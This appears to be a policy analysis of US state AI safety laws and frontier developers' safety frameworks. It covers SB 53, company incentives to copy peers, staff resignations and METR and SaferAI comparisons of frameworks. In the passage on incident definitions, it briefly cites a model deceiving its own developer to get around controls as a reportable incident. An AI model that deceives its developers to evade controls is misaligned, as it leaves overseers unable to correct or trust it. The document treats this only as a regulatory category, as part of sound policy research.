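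The state of the art differs from industry custom because it is the best that developers know how to do, so a company can't meet it by pointing out that most of its rivals do less. Judge Hand took a similar view of the tugs without working radios. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice and thinks it may shape expectations worldwide.

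The best methods for testing frontier models come largely from the companies that build them. If no leading developer invests in a test for some danger, a regulator will struggle to show that the test is part of the state of the art. Companies are also the first to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold and whether its remaining risk is acceptable. In its governance framework, OpenAI describes the decision about thresholds as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence. The European Commission can ask to see the evidence, which an American attorney general can't do as easily before a lawsuit, but if it disputes a company's decision, the company will know the model better than the Commission does.

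### Why the states settled on companies' own documents

Before Senator Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53, he wrote a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024 after heavy opposition from industry. According to CSIS, SB 1047 would have placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely (a "kill switch"), which none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan requires. After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report, which came out in June 2025 and recommended more transparency.

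SB 53 nearly made audits compulsory too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* describes a version that would have required developers to have their compliance with their own safety protocols audited every year from 2030, which would have given the young auditing industry time to grow. Under the final text, companies only have to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. New York dropped a similar audit requirement after what CSIS calls fierce opposition.

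The remaining requirements were close to what the companies were already doing. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and wrote that it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that the major developers had established published frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. Legislators had a good reason to start with a duty that several companies already met, since it was plainly workable. It also placed little extra burden on those companies.

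CSIS found that the bills that passed were the ones that mirrored industry practice, but it looked at only six state bills, so one exception matters. Illinois is a partial exception. Its audit requirement went further than what the other two states had managed to pass, yet the House approved the bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Industry practice evidently doesn't set a firm limit on what a legislature will require. But even the Illinois audit is largely against the company's own rules.

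### A vague promise is safer to make

Suppose one company promises to give outside testers six weeks with every new model, and another promises to seek outside input "where appropriate". A rival then announces a release, and both companies launch after two weeks of testing. Although they have taken the same care, the first has broken its framework and can be fined, while the second has probably complied.

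The fine would be too small to make the first company keep its promise. If each week of delay costs $10 million in lost sales, launching four weeks early is worth $40 million, and California can ask for at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue even for the smallest company covered. A state might count several violations, but it would need 40, each fined at the maximum, to cancel the gain.

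A company's lawyers would still prefer the second wording, because a breach also brings bad publicity and can be used against the company in a negligence case. The statutes don't reward firmer promises, so each specific commitment adds legal risk without any legal benefit. Companies may have other reasons to be specific, such as attracting customers or researchers.

OpenAI's governance framework is more definite about steps that California already requires than about consulting outside experts. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from experts, and that this may include independent evaluators. It commits to reviewing the framework at least once every 12 months and publishing material changes within 30 days, both of which California requires. This is weak evidence about motive, because OpenAI wrote the document after the law passed and there is no earlier version to compare.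 Some of the caution may also reflect real uncertainty. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory, and few people would claim to know how to measure that risk.

The laws limit how vague a framework can be. A document that skipped one of the ten topics would not comply, and New York's demand for detail should rule out the emptiest statements. How much detail California should expect is still undecided. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts this among the early choices that will shape how the state manages these risks for years.

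A company can also avoid a breach by revising its framework first. All three states allow this, provided that the developer publishes any material change and the reason for it within 30 days. On a plain reading, a company could drop its six-week testing period on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the change and its reason weeks later. It would still have to give a reason, which no developer had to do before 2026.

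### What outsiders learn

The case for these laws rests more on the information they produce than on the fines they impose. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed. The law lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose their evidence, and gives officials some means of checking it. Legislators can then use what everybody has learned to write later laws.

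By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Customers, journalists and rival researchers can compare this summary with the company's framework and ask why a promised test isn't mentioned. Competitors can also see which companies do more, which might lead the weaker ones to improve or show the stronger ones how little they could get away with.

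State officials get more information than the public does. Large developers must send California regular summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models in internal use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from public-records requests. The public will see only anonymised totals, which California must publish yearly from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

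California's definition of an incident leaves a large gap. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. Otherwise, an incident must involve catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would therefore be reportable only if it injured someone, did enormous damage or involved that kind of deception. Older industries learned much of what they know about safety from near misses, but California only invites the public to report incidents and developers to report those involving less advanced models. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the state needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and to build its capacity to evaluate models.

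Their judgement that SB 53 is a critical first step deserves attention, but one of the writers has since joined Anthropic and another now works for the California office that receives the incident reports. A member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

Employees can also reveal whether a company follows its framework. California protects staff who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general that their company has violated the law, and ignoring its own framework is a violation. Illinois copied this protection, while New York's Act has none. An engineer who knows that the company skipped a promised test may be a better check on it than anything it publishes.

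*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that information helps only if somebody can act on it. Officials who learned of an imminent catastrophe would need the legal authority to respond quickly, and the group argues that a federal law should provide it. SB 53 lets the attorney general sue for a fine, which would do little to stop an attack that was only days away.

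### One company, two documents

When a law punishes companies for breaking their own promises, it matters which promises the law covers. Two companies keep a separate compliance document, and Anthropic was the first major developer to publish one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to describe what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law.

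For cyberattacks, the top tier in OpenAI's governance framework describes almost the same abilities as the Critical level in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, but the consequences differ. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development as well as before release. The governance framework doesn't attach a particular safeguard to any tier. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and it applies the process to internal use in only some cases.

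In August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra because it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Because of this difference, continuing the work would have broken OpenAI's voluntary promise but might not have violated the document it wrote for California.

The comparison supports the suspicion that companies will put their firmer promises where a breach has milder consequences. It doesn't show that OpenAI takes less care than before, and Astra is evidence that the voluntary document still has some effect. There are also ordinary reasons for keeping the two documents separate. The governance framework has to satisfy both Californian and European definitions, and its updates go through OpenAI's legal department, which would slow revisions to a technical policy.

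Anthropic's legal compliance framework is broader in some respects than its voluntary policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary document, defines "catastrophic risk" in a footnote as harms on the scale of threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. California's definition includes much smaller disasters, which Anthropic addresses in its compliance framework. The framework also covers cyberattacks, for which version 3.0 of the voluntary policy had no threshold. Under the voluntary policy, Anthropic also sets goals in new safety roadmaps, but it expressly describes these goals as public targets that it will grade itself on, not as hard commitments.

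California's SB 53 may apply even to promises that a company makes only in its voluntary document. The law bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. It also defines a framework as written protocols for assessing and reducing such risks, so OpenAI's Preparedness Framework arguably counts as one, whatever the company calls it. Anthropic has praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies can't quietly abandon their commitments. But if the attorney general accepts that only the compliance document counts, a company could weaken its voluntary policy without having to explain the change to the state.

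## Why managers and organisations copy their peers

An AI company can end up with much the same safety practices as its rivals without any advice from lawyers. The people who choose them have careers to protect, and the company wants customers, regulators and investors to think it responsible. Economists have studied how career concerns lead managers to copy one another, and sociologists have studied how organisations become alike because they seek approval. Most of this research is older than frontier AI, so it is more useful for suggesting explanations of AI companies' behaviour than for confirming them.

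### Being wrong in company

A bad decision does less damage to a manager's reputation if other respected managers made it too. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) modelled this effect in *Herd Behavior and Investment*. They found that in some circumstances managers copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information, which economists call reputational herding. This can be rational for managers who care about their standing in the job market, but it is inefficient for society because their information goes unused.

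In the model, two managers, Anna and Ben, decide one after the other whether to invest. Each is either able or not, and nobody, including them, knows which. An able manager gets a useful private hint about whether the investment will succeed, while a less able one gets only noise. If both are able, they get the same hint, because they are responding to the same evidence. Employers later see what each manager chose and how the investment turned out, and revise their opinions of each manager's ability.

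To see how this works, suppose that half of all managers are able, that an able manager's hint is right 80% of the time, and that a less able manager's hint is right half the time. The investment is as likely to succeed as to fail. If employers assume that Anna and Ben each followed their own hint, they will put the chance that Ben is able at:

| | Ben agreed with Anna | Ben disagreed with Anna |
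|---|---|---|
| Ben was right | 65% | 53% |
| Ben was wrong | 46% | 13% |

Being wrong alone is by far the worst result for Ben. Two able managers would have agreed, so a disagreement means that at least one manager isn't able, and the outcome suggests that it's Ben. If both managers were wrong, employers may think that both are able but had misleading evidence.

Now suppose Anna invests and Ben's hint is that the investment will fail. He has no reason to trust his hint more than hers, so he thinks the odds are even. If he disagrees with her, the employers' estimate will be either 53% or 13%, an average of 33%. If he copies her, employers may realise that he would have done so whatever his hint was. If so, they learn nothing about him and their estimate stays at 50%, which is still much better than 33%. Ben would have to be about 92% sure that Anna was wrong before disagreeing helped his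 reputation.

In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that managers will usually herd even if able managers don't receive matching hints. In the example, Ben would then need to be only about 65% sure that Anna was wrong to decide against copying her. Employers would no longer treat disagreement as a bad sign in itself, but copying would still be safer when Ben was in doubt.

A head of safety choosing between a rival's test and an untried one is in a position like Ben's. But unlike Ben, who cares only about his reputation, many people who work on AI safety care a great deal about whether the test works.

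Ben might also copy Anna because he thinks she knows something he doesn't. In an informational cascade, people see what others have chosen, infer that the others had good reasons, and set aside their own doubts. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) reviews theories of both kinds of copying, which can look the same from outside. One difference is that a manager who copies to learn would do so even if nobody found out, while a manager who wants protection from blame needs others to see it. Tests that AI companies run privately and never announce would therefore be better evidence of their motives than the tests they publish.

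Greater openness may encourage copying. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) models people who invest other people's money. In the model, investors with good reputations pay for their own research, while those with poor reputations copy others. Requiring all investors to disclose their investments more frequently protects clients but also makes copying easier. Laws that require AI companies to publish their frameworks could similarly encourage copying. However, copying a good safeguard is less of a problem than copying a trade, because the safeguard can work just as well for the second company.

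### A better test that is worse for the person who picks it

The incentive can be strong enough for a manager to turn down a test that would halve the risk. Suppose a safety manager has time for only one of two tests before a launch. The conventional test, which every rival uses, leaves a 2% chance of a serious incident, and the manager would receive 20 units of blame if one happened. The other test is unusual but leaves only a 1% chance. If an incident happened after that test, colleagues would ask why the manager didn't do what everyone else does, and the manager would receive 100 units of blame.

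| | Conventional test | Unusual test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident | 2% | 1% |
| Blame if it happens | 20 | 100 |
| Expected blame | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The unusual test would be better for the company and the public, but it more than doubles the manager's expected blame. A manager who thought only about blame would choose it only if it cut the risk below 0.4%, a fifth of the conventional level, because the blame for a failure is five times as heavy.

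If the manager had time to run both tests, the conflict would disappear. The risk would be at most 1%, and the manager could still point to the conventional test, so expected blame would fall to about 0.2. Career cover is therefore a bigger obstacle to replacing a familiar practice than to adding a new one. The conflict is most likely to persist in a race, because companies in a hurry are the least likely to run both tests.

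A company can also reduce the blame the manager would face. If the board approved the unusual test in advance and accepted responsibility for it, the manager's blame after an incident might fall from 100 units to 30, and expected blame to 0.3. A respected rival could have the same effect by adopting the test first. Once most companies used the better test, not using it would be hard to defend, so managers who had avoided it to protect themselves would have the same reason to adopt it.

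### How often managers admit to protecting themselves

Surveys suggest that managers often face choices like this. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.* (short for "cover your ass"), studied defensive decisions, in which a manager thinks one option is best for the organisation but picks another for self-protection. They surveyed a large German public administration with about 20,000 managers. Section heads passed the questionnaire down through six levels of management. It probably reached between 1,500 and 2,700 managers, and 950 replied.

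The main question was how many of the manager's ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average answer was 2.5. About 80% of the managers reported at least one, and 17% said that at least half of their decisions were defensive. The researchers consider these figures conservative, since people tend to underreport behaviour that reflects badly on them, even anonymously. But the question began with a statement that such decisions are frequent, which may have made it easier for managers to admit to them. A "defensive component" could also be a small part of a decision that the manager would have made anyway.

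Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams treated failures as something to learn from rather than looking for someone to blame. This was the strongest link in the survey, though a moderate one, with a correlation of −0.31. Together, all the factors measured explained only about 13% of the variation between managers.

In 35% of the defensive decisions that managers described, the manager was avoiding conflict, and in 19% the manager was giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager hired an internal candidate because the bosses wanted it, despite being fairly confident that an outside applicant would do the job better. Few of these decisions involved copying other organisations. Unlike doctors, most of the managers did not see legal consequences as an important reason for deciding defensively. This supports treating protection against career damage as separate from protection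 against legal liability, because managers evidently protect themselves even when they don't expect a lawsuit.

The survey can't show that a culture of blame causes defensive decisions, since managers who decide defensively may also describe their teams more harshly. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an experiment in which 315 managers responded to invented scenarios. The managers made more defensive decisions when both the people in the scenario could not safely speak up or admit mistakes and their leader did not seem authentic. Either a safe team or an authentic leader was enough to remove most of the problem. Managers may behave differently in real life, where more is at stake.

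None of the managers in the survey ran an AI company, and a public office with long careers and six levels of hierarchy is a very different workplace, so the 25% figure shouldn't be applied to AI safety decisions. But the conditions that go with defensive decisions, such as uncertain outcomes and fear of being singled out, are easy to imagine at a company about to release a powerful model.

### Why organisations grow alike

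Whole organisations also need to look competent to people who can't easily judge their work. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt departments, job titles and procedures because society regards them as the proper way to do things. For example, parents can't easily tell how much their children are learning, but they can see that a school has qualified teachers, a timetable and a written curriculum. A school without these would struggle to attract pupils or money even if its lessons were excellent.

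*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three ways that organisations in the same field become similar, a process it calls institutional isomorphism. In coercive isomorphism, governments or other powerful bodies press organisations, formally or informally, to adopt a practice. In mimetic isomorphism, organisations that are unsure what works copy one that seems successful. In normative isomorphism, people who share a profession, training and contacts bring the same ideas wherever they work.

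The Seoul commitments put only mild coercive pressure on AI companies, because a company that broke its promise faced no penalty beyond embarrassment. California's law is coercive in the ordinary sense because it imposes fines, but the leading companies already had safety frameworks when it passed.

AI companies were likely to imitate each other's safety policies from the start. DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to copy most when they don't understand which methods work and have few examples to choose from. Both conditions held in the autumn of 2023, when nobody knew how to keep a much more capable model safe and Anthropic's policy was the only published framework. OpenAI published its own three months later, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it copied, because both companies had been hearing similar proposals from outside researchers. There is better evidence of borrowing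 in OpenAI's 2026 governance framework, where the company acknowledges that it drew on METR and industry practice.

Normative copying happens through a small community of specialists at the companies, METR and the Frontier Model Forum, where competing developers can agree on a common vocabulary. Staff also move between the companies and to evaluators such as METR. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI (Huamani 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*), and several more OpenAI staff had joined them by July 2026 (Chang 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*). Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and announced that he would join METR (Benton 2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*).

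These moves can spread lessons, since an engineer who has seen a safeguard fail will warn the next employer about it. They can also strengthen the incentive in Scharfstein and Stein's model. A safety researcher whose next employer is likely to be a rival or an evaluator benefits from a reputation for methods that the whole field respects. People who have learned the same methods may also choose the same test because they believe in it, without thinking about blame.

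### When the procedure and the work come apart

Meyer and Rowan also explained why an organisation's procedures may have little effect on its work. A procedure that impresses outsiders can get in the way of the job, and different outsiders may make incompatible demands. The organisation can avoid these conflicts by keeping the procedure on paper and letting staff work as before. This practice, called decoupling, lasts longest when nobody inspects the work closely. Managers may trust their staff and prefer not to check, so they are not necessarily lying.

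In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished this gap between policy and practice from a gap between practice and its goal. A restaurant whose staff sign the cleaning log without cleaning has a gap between policy and practice. If they clean the dining room every hour but never the kitchen, the log is accurate, but customers still get food poisoning. Bromley and Powell argued that closer auditing makes empty policies rarer but can leave organisations diligently carrying out practices that don't serve their purpose.

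The audits that Illinois will require can expose a policy that a company doesn't follow, but not a weak test that it runs faithfully. Shared practices can make weak tests harder to spot, because if all the leading developers test for the same abilities in the same way, an auditor has no differing results that might reveal a gap.

### How courts came to accept employers' procedures

Decoupled procedures can still protect an organisation in court. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American courts often didn't look past them. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure how to comply. Employers responded with written policies, complaint procedures and equal-opportunity offices, often because personnel managers and lawyers recommended them as protection. Judges gradually came to see these structures as signs that an employer treated people fairly.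 Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law is supposed to regulate help to determine what it requires.

In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and four colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished judges who merely mentioned an employer's procedures from judges who deferred to them, meaning that they accepted them as evidence of compliance without asking whether the procedures worked. Deference became more common over time. It was most likely when the people suing had little power and when the judge had to rule on something hard to observe directly.

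In two 1998 cases, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, the Supreme Court ruled that an employer can defend itself against some claims of harassment by a supervisor if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. An employee who doesn't complain for fear of retaliation may therefore lose a case that a complaint would have helped them win.

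Some of the same conditions exist in AI safety, since California leaves the content of safety frameworks largely to developers. Judges and juries can't easily tell whether a developer evaluated a model well, but they can see that the developer has a framework, a safety committee and a long test report. If judges come to treat these as proof of care, companies will have helped write the standard that protects them.

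Negligence cases so far suggest the opposite. Hurwitz and Lu found that complying with a standard almost never settled a technology case in the defendant's favour. The kind of claim may explain part of the difference. A discrimination case often depends on why a manager made a decision, which nobody can see, while a machine that crushes someone's hand is plainly dangerous. AI catastrophes could fall in between, because the damage would be obvious but few outsiders would understand the safeguards. The victims of a large attack would also include governments and big companies, which have far more influence than most employees who sue.

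The study by Edelman and her colleagues shows that courts can start giving legal credit for a procedure before anyone knows whether it works. They measured what judges wrote, so the study doesn't establish that employers' procedures failed to reduce discrimination.

### When copying spreads something useful

Institutional isomorphism can explain almost any similarity between organisations, so it needs a test that it could fail. If companies published safety frameworks before governments asked for them, a sociologist can call it imitation, and if they published them afterwards, the sociologist can call it coercion.

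In *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983), Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker studied American cities that replaced political patronage with civil service hiring between 1880 and 1935. A city's own characteristics helped to predict whether it adopted the reform early, which suggests that the early cities were responding to their own problems. Those characteristics no longer predicted adoption in later years, when civil service hiring had become something a proper city was expected to have.

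AI companies fit this pattern loosely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the first three frameworks. They built some of the most capable models, so they had the most obvious need for one. Later adopters include Naver, G42 and Cohere, which were not among the leading developers. However, twelve companies are too few for a statistical test, and the Seoul deadline would have produced many late adopters whatever their reasons.

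Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the late adopters' frameworks were useless. A city that introduced civil service exams only because its neighbours had them could still end up with better clerks. Similarly, an AI company that copies a rival's filter against requests for help with weapons will block some of those requests whatever its motive. Imitation is most worrying when the first company's choice was a guess, or when a copied safeguard doesn't suit the copier's models. Similarities between the frameworks can't show whether either is the case.

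### What departing staff have said

Staff who resign can describe pressures that don't appear in a company's documents, and several resigned publicly in 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic on 8 September. Huamani reports that he wrote on X that the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

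Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving them up is good evidence that he meant what he said, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race ends up cutting corners. He was therefore warning about incentives as an insider, without accusing Anthropic of having broken its rules.

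Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his remark that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, people at AI companies adjust at least their public statements to what others will find respectable. But at least some senior staff could evidently speak out, since two of his colleagues backed him in public within a day or so while still working at Anthropic. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, while stressing that the risk from current models was low.

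Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests and its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The comparison with the rest of the industry doesn't answer Coxon, who had criticised the industry's two leaders together, because a company can have the best safeguards and still not have enough. Anthropic also said it would welcome a lawful and verifiable way for companies to slow down together.

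David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team soon afterwards and gave his reasons in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years at the company and written the safety reports for 12 launches, so he was well placed to compare its documents with its work. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes his complaint as being about culture rather than a missing rule. Robinson called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). But he wrote that the company was rushing from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

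OpenAI said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In the same week, it shelved the launch of a new version of Astra that had failed the company's safety tests. Cancelling a launch is expensive, so OpenAI took the tests seriously, at least in that case. It was also under intense public scrutiny at the time.

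Robinson's account fits decoupling better than copying. A company can publish a careful report on every launch and still move too fast to act carefully between launches. Haste is enough to explain that gap, and nothing in the reports of his essay suggests that OpenAI chose weaker methods because its rivals used them. Coxon didn't describe such a choice either. Both men blamed competition, which can lead a company to spend too little on safety even if nobody there is worried about blame.

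Their departures are part of a longer series. The Next Web lists several teams and leaders that OpenAI has lost since 2024, including the Superalignment team, which was supposed to get 20% of the company's computing power. Jan Leike, who helped lead that team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". When the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026, OpenAI presented the reorganisation as a way to give safety staff an earlier say in how it builds models. Outsiders can't tell from the reorganisation alone whether safety staff gained or lost influence.

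People who resign in protest are also an unusual sample. Employees who think their company is careful enough have no reason to write essays about it, and those most afraid for their careers will keep quiet. Benton gives another reason worried people stay. Many safety researchers he knows want to do what is right but feel trapped, because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. Coxon described a similar atmosphere of near-resignation, in which people put their heads down and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Such a person may follow common practice because they have concluded that one company can't change much by itself, not because they want to protect themselves from blame.

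In an open letter published by *Transformer*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked these people to leave. He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources that the public lacks, but argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough. He also admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Such motivated reasoning also differs from seeking cover, because the person sincerely thinks the practice is good enough.

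Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit that is looking for researchers, so he has an interest in the answer. His advice could also backfire, because if the people most willing to propose an unfamiliar test all left, those who remained might settle more readily for whatever rivals do. But some who leave can do more from outside, as Benton hopes to do at METR. He wants independent assessors to check companies against minimum standards for their frameworks, which would make it riskier for a company to rely on a weak practice just because it is common.

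Most employees who criticise their AI companies have stayed in their jobs. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Signing with 1,100 others carries much less personal risk than objecting alone, so being in a large group can protect dissenters as well as people who conform. The signatories asked for help in slowing every company down, which is what people would want if they thought their own employer would lose too much by slowing down alone. The letter is good evidence that many staff are worried about the pace, but it doesn't show how any of them choose a safety test.

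## How similar the published frameworks are

The twelve published frameworks have mostly the same headings, but the companies' promises under them vary a great deal. METR checked each framework for nine common elements and found an average of 82% of them. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, graded the promises in detail, and the median framework scored 18%. This variation matters in court because a company can defend itself by pointing to common practice only if other companies do much the same thing.

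### Counting the headings

The latest edition of METR's *Common Elements*, from December 2025, compares twelve frameworks. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the document. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting a release, and nine specify when or how often the company will test. Eight have conditions for halting development. Seven address full elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, for example by giving it extra tools or training, so that a test doesn't miss a dangerous ability. If every framework covered all nine of these elements, the total would be 108, and the actual total is 89.

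Six companies account for the 19 missing entries. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all nine elements, while Amazon's lacks one and Cohere's lacks five.

The 82% depends heavily on what METR chose to count. METR's first version of the comparison, in August 2024, described what the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common, so those three were almost certain to have everything on the list. The other nine companies have 62 of 81 entries, or 77%. A list of things that only some companies do would have produced a much lower figure.

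The result also depends on which companies are in the table. METR compares only companies that have published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading developers, and four of them (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) have none. If those four count as zero, the nine have 42 of 81 entries, or 52%. This second group may be the fairer guide to industry custom, and only a narrow majority of it, five of the nine, has published a framework.

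Companies that cover the same risk can also set different thresholds for it. Eleven of the twelve companies cover biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's High threshold applies if a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Meta's critical threshold, in the version that METR quotes, applied only if the model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a new model gave a biology student real help with a weapon, but a rival's chatbot already gave the same help, the new model could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Meta's.

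### Grading the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the same twelve companies on 65 criteria. The criteria come from a SaferAI scheme based on older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the company doesn't mention the matter, 50% means decent information with important gaps, and 100% means nothing is missing. A company that "may consider" a step gets a lower score than one that "will" take it. Two researchers split the first round of grading, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

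Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or less.

The criterion on halting shows how a score comes about. For full marks, a company must commit to pausing development or deployment whenever it can't show that its safeguards are good enough. It must also describe how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable, and how it would withdraw a model that it had already released. The scores were:

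| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI |
| 25% | G42, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Naver |
| 0% | Cohere |

OpenAI promised to halt development at its Critical threshold but did not address withdrawing a released model. Anthropic mentioned withdrawal as a last resort and used weaker language about decisions to deploy. Meta clearly promised to stop if its safeguards failed, subject to the "uniquely enable" condition. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risk was unjustifiable. xAI's score of 50% looks generous next to OpenAI's, since hedged wording is supposed to lose marks. The researchers acknowledge that grading involves judgement and published their reasoning for each score so that readers can disagree.

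Each criterion has a weight, and the four broad areas that the criteria belong to count equally. The halting criterion makes up 20% of a group that makes up 65% of its area, so its share of the total is

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325, or 3.25%.

If Google DeepMind raised its score on halting from 10% to 50%, its total would rise by only 1.3 percentage points. The totals are therefore of little use to a reader who thinks a promise to stop is the most important part of a framework.

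### Why both results hold

Five of METR's elements closely match SaferAI criteria, so comparing them can show how much a reader can infer from a heading about the commitment under it.

| Element | Frameworks with the element | Scores of those frameworks | Scores of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | 10–40% | none left |
| Security of model weights | 11 | 0–74% | 0% |
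| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 0–100% | 0% |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 10–50% | 0–50% |
| Full elicitation | 7 | 25–90% | 0% |

The two studies agree on which companies address full elicitation. METR lists seven, and the remaining five all score zero in the other study. But the seven companies' scores range from Amazon's 25% to OpenAI's 90%, a difference METR's table doesn't show.

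The studies used different criteria for the timing of tests. METR's list includes OpenAI, Meta and Amazon because it counts any timeline for testing, such as before release. Stelling and colleagues gave all three zero because they looked for a commitment to repeat the tests regularly. They gave Anthropic 100% because the version they graded set both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger new tests. Naver got 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold.

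The strangest mismatch between METR and SaferAI concerns commitments to halt. METR lists Google DeepMind among the companies that made one, but SaferAI scores it 10%. xAI isn't on METR's list but shares SaferAI's top score, partly because SaferAI's criterion also counts halting a deployment. Specialists who read the same documents closely disagreed about which companies had promised to halt, so a judge or a customer would probably find it just as hard to tell.

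The two methods produce roughly the same leaders. The six companies with all nine elements also have the six highest totals, although Amazon ties with Microsoft for sixth place. Headings are therefore a fair way to identify companies that have written hardly anything, but a poor way to distinguish among the more complete frameworks, whose totals range from 18% to 34%.

### What companies could borrow from one another

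A company that adopted the best practice found at any of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. This figure is the peer ceiling, and it is three times the median. The distance between the two varies by area:

| Area | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% | 33 |
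| Identification: finding and modelling risks | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysis: acceptable risk and thresholds | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The gap is widest in governance, where good arrangements exist but few companies have them. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has a committee of senior managers for AI risk and scores 90% for it, while nine companies score zero. Only Anthropic describes a senior executive with clear responsibility for its framework, and only OpenAI and Naver give a board committee a well-defined role. Seven companies don't mention internal audit.

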